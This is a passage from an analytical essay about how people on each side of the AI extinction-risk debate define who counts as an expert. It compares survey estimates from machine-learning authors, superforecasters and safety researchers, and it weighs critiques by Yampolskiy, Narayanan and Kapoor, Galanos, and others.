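| Time limit: 100 years or none | ESPAI authors | 14.4% and 16.2% (means) | 1.1 |
| Wording: AI in general or loss of control | ESPAI authors | 5% and 10% (medians) | 2 |
| Wording: "1 in X" with examples, or the usual form | College graduates | Not comparable with the rows above | Nearly 1,000,000 |
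| Date: 2022 or 2023 | ESPAI authors | 5% both times (medians) | 1 |
| Statistic: median or mean | ESPAI authors, 100-year question | 5% and 14.4% | 2.9 |

The eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts is the clearest example of a difference caused by who is counted. About half of the experts dropped out, so the gap also reflects who stayed to the end.

The fivefold gap between the Summit and ESPAI is harder to break down. The Summit's attendees have surely thought a lot about the subject, so the fairest comparison is with the ESPAI respondents who had also done so. They gave 9%, which narrows the gap to 2.8 times. Some of the remaining gap may come from the Summit's question, which covered every cause of extinction. If the ratio of extinction risk from all causes to risk from AI alone was the same at the Summit as among the tournament's experts, the attendees' figure for AI would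 be about 15%, and the gap would fall to 1.7 times. But people who work on AI risk probably attributed most of their 25% to AI, in which case the correction should be smaller.

That leaves a factor of between 1.7 and 2.8. Some of it must come from the field attracting people who are already worried, but two years of progress in AI, differences in wording and the people who didn't reply could also have contributed. The lower end of that range is also smaller than the unexplained difference between the 2019 survey and AI Impacts' own survey. So who is counted probably accounts for at least a near-doubling of the estimate, and perhaps for most of the fivefold gap, but the published data aren't enough to tell which.

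The organisers of the next Summit could settle much of the rest by adding one of ESPAI's extinction questions, word for word, to their survey and running it in the same month as a new round of ESPAI. The outcome, wording, time limit and date would then be the same for both groups, so only who was asked and who didn't reply could explain the difference.

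## How people who warn of catastrophe decide who is an expert

Because the choice of experts can change an estimate so much, people who argue about AI in public have a stake in who counts as one. Some of those who warn of catastrophe say that only AI safety researchers understand the danger. Others point to famous scientists, surveys of machine-learning authors, or what staff at AI companies believe. These groups do not all give the same estimate.

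### Calling the builders the wrong experts

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) makes the most explicit case for a narrow definition. Yampolskiy, the computer scientist with the 99.9% estimate, lists reasons why people doubt the danger, and several of them concern who the doubters are. Under the heading "Wrong Experts", he points out that most AI researchers specialise in branches such as computer vision, not safety. He argues that this no more makes them safety experts than writing software makes someone a cybersecurity expert. He adds that a person who knows all about cement does not necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go.

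Yampolskiy excludes more people under other headings. He writes that we listen to oncologists about cancer and ignore business executives and lawyers, yet web developers and psychologists get a hearing on AI safety. He adds that many commentators seem not to know the literature on AI risk, so they cannot contribute much. Researchers and executives whose careers and stock options depend on AI have a conflict of interest, like the tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Anyone who applied all these tests would be left with AI safety researchers and few others.

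The starting point is sound, because training an image classifier doesn't teach anyone how a far more capable system might escape human control, and few of ESPAI's respondents had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Field also found that the people least familiar with AI safety worried least, which fits the argument, though the correlation was weak.

Rules about emergency exits are based on real fires, but nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. The case for expecting one depends partly on predictions about how future systems will work, and the people who build today's systems may know as much about that as anyone.

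The conflict-of-interest argument also applies to both sides, because a safety researcher's funding and standing depend on the risk being serious. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, reply in a footnote that the field cannot be much of a scheme to collect money. They say humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all its researchers lost their jobs. That is true, but the researchers would still have a conflict of interest because they would lose their jobs.

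### A word from the climate debate

Yampolskiy also calls some doubters "AI risk deniers", a term dating to a 2015 paper of his. The 2021 paper defines the term with wording adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial: "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk".

People who deny climate change contradict a large body of published measurements, but it is harder to say what an AI risk denier contradicts. In one passage, Yampolskiy describes the consensus as that "of the AI Safety community". If only AI safety researchers count as experts, and people mostly join the field after deciding that the risk is serious, they will agree that it is serious whether or not it is.

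In the paper, Yampolskiy reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems. He considers "skepticism" a fairer word for doubts about superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. This is a large concession, since estimates of extinction risk are mostly about future systems.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe denialists less carefully, as people who hold, among other things, that AI's benefits "far outweigh any potential risks". In the London team's survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. Not all of them would say the benefits far outweigh the risks, but the description could still fit a large part of the profession.

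They also sort sceptical arguments by the "type of mistaken thinking" behind each, which labels an argument as wrong before the reader has seen it. One of their examples is the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said that studying the safety of artificial general intelligence before anyone understands it is like designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that the AI safety community's many publications contradict this view, and single out the work of "the co-author of this paper in particular". The publications show that people are doing such research, but Littman doubted whether it would be useful.

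Yampolskiy uses a word as strong as "denier" because denial of climate change delayed governments, and AI may leave them far less time. His paper compares AI quickly improving itself to superintelligence with global temperatures rising by 100 degrees in a week. Such a danger would justify impatience with bad arguments, but calling people deniers also discourages those with good ones. Because the field has never been able to check its forecasts against an outcome, it needs critics more than climate science does.

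### Famous names and large surveys

The same 2021 paper also appeals to a much wider group. Yampolskiy writes that a "broad consensus" exists in the AI safety community "and beyond it" on the need to devote resources to making AI safe. He cites open letters "signed by thousands of leading practitioners", including one about autonomous weapons. The paper would therefore count a computer-vision specialist's signature as expert support while dismissing the same specialist's doubts about the danger as coming from the wrong kind of expert. Its chart of sceptical arguments lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" under "Biased objections".

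There is a fair defence of this. Anyone who works on AI can judge whether safety deserves more effort, but it may take special study to judge how likely a catastrophe is. A person could consistently trust the wide group on the first question and the narrow group on the second. However, the definition of denial requires a scientific consensus on the risk itself, and the letters show broad agreement only on the need for more effort.

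Yampolskiy is the clearest example of someone using both definitions. Most people who cite famous scientists have never called the builders of AI the wrong experts, so it would be unfair to accuse them of switching definitions. Axios, for instance, responded to the uproar over Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by noting that some of AI's most influential figures had said similar things for years. It listed Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Elon Musk at up to 20% and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 25%. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

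Hinton himself soon told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Yoshua Bengio had issued a similar warning in May, according to the same article.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, turned instead to ESPAI, the survey of machine-learning authors. She cited its 2022 median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control, and called it close to Hubinger's figure. But ESPAI's question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive, while Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years. Someone who answers 10% to ESPAI's question is probably a good deal less worried than Hubinger.

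These appeals counter the charge that only cranks and salespeople worry about extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and few of the researchers who answered ESPAI had any special interest in the subject. But the Turing Award does not settle the matter, because Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the pause letter, shared it with Hinton and Bengio. Researchers such as Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer ESPAI, also do not accept that the survey represents their views.

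Anyone who warns of catastrophe and cites machine-learning authors to show that concern is mainstream has to accept those authors' median estimate of 5%. They cannot then present the 25% given by safety leaders as what "the experts" think.

### What people inside the companies believe

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off these exchanges, was 27 and worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had worked for about four months. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which drew more than 150 million views. In the most widely shared sentence, he claimed that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

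Coxon qualified his claim elsewhere in the thread, in a passage that TechSpot quotes. He wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. So even by his account, the belief is much stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

The group said to hold the belief changed size as others repeated the claim. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in which Coxon warned that "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life, and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke of "the very people building this technology". Nolan's article dropped "many" from the remark about OpenAI, so the remark applied to the staff in general. Hubinger had written that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and The Next Web reported this as the belief of his company's staff.

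The deadlines also differed. Coxon's was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) summarised Hubinger as giving more than 10% "this decade", which would make the estimate far more alarming.

Other company researchers backed Coxon within days. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more statements from researchers. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said "many researchers" shared it.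 Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was frightened by the pace of progress but did not know what probability to give literal extinction.

Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research released video statements by current and former AI company staff. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that in one of them Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI gave no number and said nobody knows whether AI will cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

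*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Hubinger's number as a personal estimate but concludes that "everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real". The people quoted are a poor sample for that conclusion. Hubinger, Marks, Turner, Nanda and Ceron Uribe all worked on making AI safe, and people usually take such jobs because they think the danger is real. Coxon, who trained models, is a useful exception, but colleagues who disagreed with him had little reason to say so to an audience of millions, weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares.

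### How one could check the claim

Coxon's sentence is about what a group of people believes, so a survey could test it, but only after someone defined its terms. "The people building AI" might mean the few thousand who train the largest models, everyone who works at the companies, or everyone who publishes machine-learning research. "Could" needs a probability attached, because people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two all think it could happen.

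Some figures already exist for the widest group, though none uses Coxon's deadline. In ESPAI, respondents in companies and those in universities both gave a median of 5%. Karanam reports that about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that this share was also much the same in industry and academia. Working in industry does not in itself seem to make researchers more fearful. But these surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and most people in industry do not work on the most advanced models, so the surveys cannot show that Coxon was wrong about his colleagues.

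To find out, an outside body would have to draw names at random from the companies' staff lists, promise anonymity, and ask for the probability of extinction by the end of 2030. It would also need a much higher response rate than ESPAI's. If it invited 400 people and 300 replied, 210 answers of 5% or more would represent a majority of all 400, whatever the 100 who didn't reply thought. The companies could make that rate possible by giving people time to answer at work.

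The same survey could test what Marks said about seniority. Among machine-learning authors in general, people with 20 years or more in their field were slightly less likely than others to see a serious chance of an extremely bad outcome. Anthropic may well be different, since its founders left OpenAI and have long presented the company as the safety-minded one. If its most senior people are the most worried, that could be because they were already worried when they started it, rather than because of anything they have seen since.

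Several critics disputed the danger itself, which leaves open whether company staff believe in it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explained the reaction by saying that "fear sells".

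Others suspected the companies of deliberately promoting fear of catastrophe. Coxon has a good answer to this. He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before they would have vested. Drake Thomas, who still worked there, said he would give up all of his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Their readiness to lose money is good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that their colleagues are, and weaker still that the technology is dangerous.

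Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The company also planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither statement shows what its staff think. As chief executive, Amodei speaks for a company with shares to sell, and companies list as many risks as they can in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### How a shared worry became a field

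Twenty years ago, most computer scientists would not have recognized Hubinger's job title, Alignment Science lead. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues investigate how that changed in the 2024 study discussed earlier. They treat AI safety as an epistemic community and ask what keeps it going. They trace how effective altruism and the study of existential risk brought separate groups together, then examine four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

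Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a reading group, discovers forums that debate the future of AI, and chooses a career to reduce the risk. After taking a job at a technology company, the student keeps reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues say that many real careers look much like this. They also say that each activity reinforces the others, and that members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up in 2022 by funding many of the community's projects. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that year, but the community carried on.

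The notice for Ahmed's talk in Princeton University's *CITP Seminar* calls understanding this culture "crucial" to evaluating the community's claims. Understanding the culture helps explain why its members agree, but it cannot show that they are wrong, because every new discipline has had to find money, train students and decide which problems deserve a prize. The study also largely leaves out parallel groups such as AI ethics, so it cannot show that AI safety is more close-knit than they are. The special issue in which it appeared also had a position of its own. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors' view that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

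Some of the best evidence of insularity comes from a source closer to the field, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. It describes the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss one another's work. To join, they must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on a larger sister site. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough. The article also describes a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is Transformer's main funder and has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

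On one forum for safety researchers, the few comments under the abstract of Ahmed's study mainly complained that it was hard to read. Other researchers accept part of the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 members of the field, includes insularity among the mistakes that interviewees named. Some defend working outside universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe".

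That history is a reasonable excuse for building separate institutions, but someone outside them still needs to check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses this need with a proposed code of eight principles for AI safety research, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Reviewers, funders and companies would score papers against the code. Under the proposal, researchers should examine every claim that a system is safe as though it were false, and demand stronger evidence where a failure would do more harm.

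A pilot study for the proposal looked at ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. The proposal's author did all the coding. The sample contained no ordinary machine-learning papers, so the pilot cannot show whether alignment research is checked less well than other AI research.

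Under the proposal, as in Yampolskiy's view, skill in mainstream AI research is not enough to establish that a system is safe. But the proposal's test is how others have checked a claim, so an outsider's work could pass and a well-known safety researcher's could fail. This answers the charge of insularity better than a list of the right experts would. It would help less with estimates of extinction, because independent researchers can repeat an experiment on a model's behaviour but have no comparable way to check an estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

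## How people who doubt catastrophe decide who is an expert

If nobody can check an estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe, it is hard to say what would make someone an expert on it. Some doubters conclude that nobody is. Others accept that experts exist but don't count the people giving the warnings, because they come from other fields or have something to gain. Still others say that most experts share their doubts. The first argument contradicts the other two, which assume that experts exist, but the arguments mostly come from different people.

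### Famous people from other fields

In the mid-2010s, many of the best-known warnings about AI came from people who had never worked on it. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, calls them "expanding experts". *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) follows their statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos accepts that they were experts in their own fields but doubts that they knew much about AI. People who did know about it were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommends involving them in making policy.

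*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) identifies the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates as among the main figures. Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited him. These citations show that the people drafting the proposals had noticed his warning, but not that it changed what they wrote.

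Galanos describes what philosophers call "epistemic trespassers", people with expertise in one area who pass judgement in another. The Prindle Institute's *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* gives the example of James Cameron, who directed the first *Terminator* film and told an interviewer that he had warned everyone in 1984. Directing films or studying black holes doesn't teach anyone how software behaves, and newspapers quote such people because they are famous. Yampolskiy uses the same argument against computer-vision specialists who doubt the danger, so both sides accept the principle.

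However, some early warnings came from insiders as well as outsiders. In May 2014 Hawking and Tegmark published an article in *The Independent* urging readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, also co-wrote the article, according to a University of Nottingham blog. In his thesis, Galanos also points out that Hawking's remark resembles one made in 1950 by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

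The charge has been much harder to make since 2023, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among those giving the warnings. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos still says that Hawking and Musk had little or no knowledge of AI programming, but explains Hinton's influence differently. Neural network researchers had long avoided the label "AI", and their rivals dismissed their work as advanced statistics. Galanos argues that Hinton's return to the label and his media commentary on existential risk helped make neural networks synonymous with AI. This may explain why people listen to Hinton, but it gives no reason to think he is wrong.

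The objection is still valid in a narrower form. Hinton knows how neural networks learn, but an estimate of extinction risk also depends on how governments and companies would react, which his research did not cover. The same limit applies to the insiders who disagree with him. The Living Library reposted a report in which Yann LeCun called the fears "preposterously ridiculous" and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called them "an absurd use of our time". Counting only insiders as experts would also exclude many columnists who think the danger is hype.

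Bringing in more AI specialists, as Galanos recommends, would not produce a disinterested panel either. For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 specialists in Britain. They said hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear too much, but many admitted exaggerating a little when they applied for funding.

### When nobody can be an expert

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, make the more radical argument that nobody has the knowledge needed to put a useful number on the risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the political principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. An official who acts on a forecaster's probability therefore has to be able to explain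 where it came from. The paper then examines the possible sources.

Most risk estimates, such as an insurer's, rest on similar past cases. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

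A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent theory or data for AI, because the unknowns are future inventions and how people will govern them.

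That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. These estimates differ at least a hundredfold, though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

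Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is a poor guide to whether they overestimate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million risk a probability 10,000 times too high. Suppose they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common ways of grading forecasts.

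These numbers depend on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 140,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If the questions were all about rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about 1,400 would be enough, which a determined organiser could set. But skill at predicting rare floods or bankruptcies might not carry over to AI, so the objection about track records still depends on the lack of similar cases.

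Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and in the safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Logarithmic scoring also encourages forecasters who are unsure of the right figure to aim high, because giving zero probability to an event that then happens earns an infinitely bad score. A footnote acknowledges reasons why estimates might be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because, they say, the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom.

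Some critics reject Narayanan and Kapoor's whole approach. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something and can apply to an event that has never happened. This criticism is partly mistaken, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that unique events can have probabilities and object only to using estimates of AI catastrophe in public policy.

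A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found a more serious problem. The two say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a judgement about existential risk, with no more past cases or theory behind it than the estimates they reject. The reader also asked why they would require policies to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

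Unreliable estimates also don't mean that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether officials believe in a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Confusing the two could lead to very bad policy, as they say, but even the lower figure would justify a serious effort, and they do not ask governments to do nothing.

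If officials must use somebody's figures, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because earlier research found that training in forecasting helps predictions more than knowledge of the subject does. They would give no "deference" to the "self-styled AI safety community" on AI safety, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' guesses. *Artificial Canaries*, an academic chapter on early-warning signs in AI, advises only against giving such surveys too much weight, partly because they define expertise narrowly and their respondents have no training in forecasting.

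Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI's progress and its economic effects, since forecasters can build a track record on them. This concession matters more than they allow, because the risk of catastrophe may depend heavily on the pace of progress. Experts on the LEAP panel, for instance, saw far more danger in rapid progress than in slow. Someone who has repeatedly been right about that pace therefore knows more than most people about one of the main inputs to an estimate of catastrophic risk, though not about the others.

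Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The paper rejects the tendency of both utopian and dystopian writers to treat AI as something like a separate species. It counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. The label affects who counts as an expert, because economic historians know something useful about AI's dangers if it spreads as electricity did, but much less if it is more like a new species.

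*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them all low priority. *AI is not normal technology* grants that the pair may be roughly right about jobs up to 2035, but argues that the question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Some of AI's critics also dislike the label "normal technology". Watters (2026) rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

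In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but not their views on safety. The two replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explain that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They don't expect a smooth transition by default, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be "at real risk".

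They still prefer strengthening those defences to restricting AI. They argue that restrictions would gain little time because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. But this reply is about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it does not add to their case against estimates of extinction through loss of control.

### What the people giving warnings stand to gain

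Doubters can also accept that someone understands AI and still not believe them. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) called the warnings "self-serving fear-mongering" that would help the technology giants keep their lead. Large companies can afford to comply with strict rules that would ruin a small competitor. Spiked added that it was "almost irrelevant" whether the experts believed what they said. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly criticizes technology "prophets" who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it.

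The accusation has political backing in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Political campaign groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

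President Trump has stressed a different danger, that of losing the race for "super intelligence". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes him telling the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He does not accuse anyone of bad faith in that passage.

People who doubt catastrophe can point to financial ties. According to the Inquirer, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Two of the most influential, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Safety groups have recently begun to pay for videos. One, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of a popular science channel that got 1.8 million views. People who depend on a few donors may find it hard to say that the danger is smaller than they thought.

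Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told the Inquirer that safety advocates were not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But Kokotajlo saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. If so, the ties could lead advocates to propose weaker measures than they think necessary, the opposite of what the doubters suspect.

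The accusers have interests too. Sacks has started his own campaign group, and Meta and OpenAI would have to obey the rules their groups oppose. OpenAI is on both sides of the argument, since it also endorsed its employees' statement on pacing AI research.

A motive to exaggerate can make a warning uninformative, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose a company would say its product might kill everyone whether or not this was true, because the claim makes the product sound powerful. A listener who put the risk at 5% beforehand should still put it at 5%, not lower it to 1%. The argument from motive also works only against people who have the motive, so it is weak against people who have left the companies, such as Hinton and Jacob Coxon.

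Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also thinks it would be wrong to call people charlatans for believing superintelligence is imminent, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the idea seriously.

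Cal Newport, a computer scientist, dismisses the Anthropic employees' warnings without relying on their motives. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, making language models larger will not be nearly enough, and the companies' talk of AI improving itself recycles an idea from the 1960s. Newport may be wrong, and the age of an idea is no argument against it. But other researchers can test claims about what the technology can do more easily than claims about somebody's sincerity.

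### A majority that nobody counted

The Inquirer's article also states that "most AI experts in academia and industry" say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. According to the article, these experts argue that the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The article names no survey and quotes none of these experts, so a reader can't tell who counted them or how.

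The claim could still be true, depending on what "imminent" means. The LEAP panel's experts saw very little risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 but a 5% risk by 2100, so an expert can belong to the Inquirer's majority and still worry about the rest of the century. No large survey described so far asked whether the claims have scientific support. A person could answer no and still worry, believing there is little scientific evidence either way.

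Doubters can cite some real majorities. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They present it as an example of researchers correcting how the public sees their field. The survey is only indirectly relevant to the danger, because companies can change their approach.

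MacDonald's blog post *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* answers that they don't, and it includes the count behind that answer. Eleven experts had replied to the question on a website, and MacDonald excluded one whose expertise was only adjacent to AI. Of the other ten, six thought an existential threat unlikely, two extremely unlikely, one likely and one near certain. MacDonald then looked up how often other researchers had cited those who doubted the threat, and the lowest figure was 246 citations.

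Even if the ten had been a random sample of AI experts, the true share of doubters could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. "Unlikely" is also broad. Most people would call a 5% chance unlikely, so all eight could have agreed with ESPAI's median respondent. Opinions that look alarming as percentages can look reassuring when reported as a count of answers such as "unlikely".

### Scholars of boundaries who draw them too

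Many sociologists who study how people claim expertise have themselves taken a side in this debate. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk, and they call this finding a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They may be right that today's social and technical risks should come first, but asking researchers what worries them most can't settle that. It is sensible to track asteroids even though few people would name them as their greatest worry.

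The London team also borrows a term from Narayanan and Kapoor, interpreting the survey answers as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. But the survey took place before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay of that name, and the many respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable may not see AI as normal.

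*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) starts out more neutral. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a sociologist's term for an idea that different communities can share loosely without agreeing on what it means. A 2022 White House document used "safety" to cover discrimination and bias, while a Californian bill used it mainly for mass casualties and enormous financial damage, so a system could be safe by one definition and unsafe by the other. By the end, however, Wang takes a side, supporting stronger employment law, bans on some uses of AI and wider public participation. Wang also says that terms such as "catastrophic risk" serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down debate.

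Sinha uses stronger language, writing that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI in September 2026. The word "hijacked" implies that the discussion rightly belonged to someone else.

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru draws attention to who is included in AI research itself. At one of the field's largest conferences in 2016, Gebru counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees, and later wrote of being worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community" rather than about machines taking over. Gebru's concern about the field is a good reason not to treat machine-learning authors as neutral judges of AI's effects on everyone else. But it applies to their reassurances as much as their warnings, and it doesn't establish how likely a takeover is.

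The London survey team asked researchers whether computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. Similar shares of researchers in companies, universities and the public sector agreed.

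## When agreement among experts is evidence and when it is manufactured

Safety researchers, their critics and the sociologists who study both have all defined expertise to suit themselves. Collins and Evans (2002), two sociologists at Cardiff University, argue in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that it is a mistake to treat every claim to expertise as just a bid for influence, and that their own discipline was encouraging this mistake. They complain that sociologists had become so good at dissolving distinctions that they could no longer say how an expert differs from anyone else.

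Historians can wait until a dispute is over to see who was right, but governments usually have to act sooner, so they need some way to recognise expertise while the experts still disagree. Collins and Evans propose treating expertise as something real that people acquire through practice, whether or not anyone calls them experts.

Collins and Evans return to phrenology in Edinburgh, one of Gieryn's cases. A historian had shown that local politics influenced what the city's scientists concluded about the brain. Collins and Evans accept this, but point out that nobody would infer that the scientists should have consulted Edinburgh's politicians about brain structure. When a court finds that judges are biased, it tries to reduce the bias rather than add to it. Similarly, showing that experts drew the boundary of their expertise for selfish reasons is no argument for replacing them with people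 who know less.

### Who knows which part of the question

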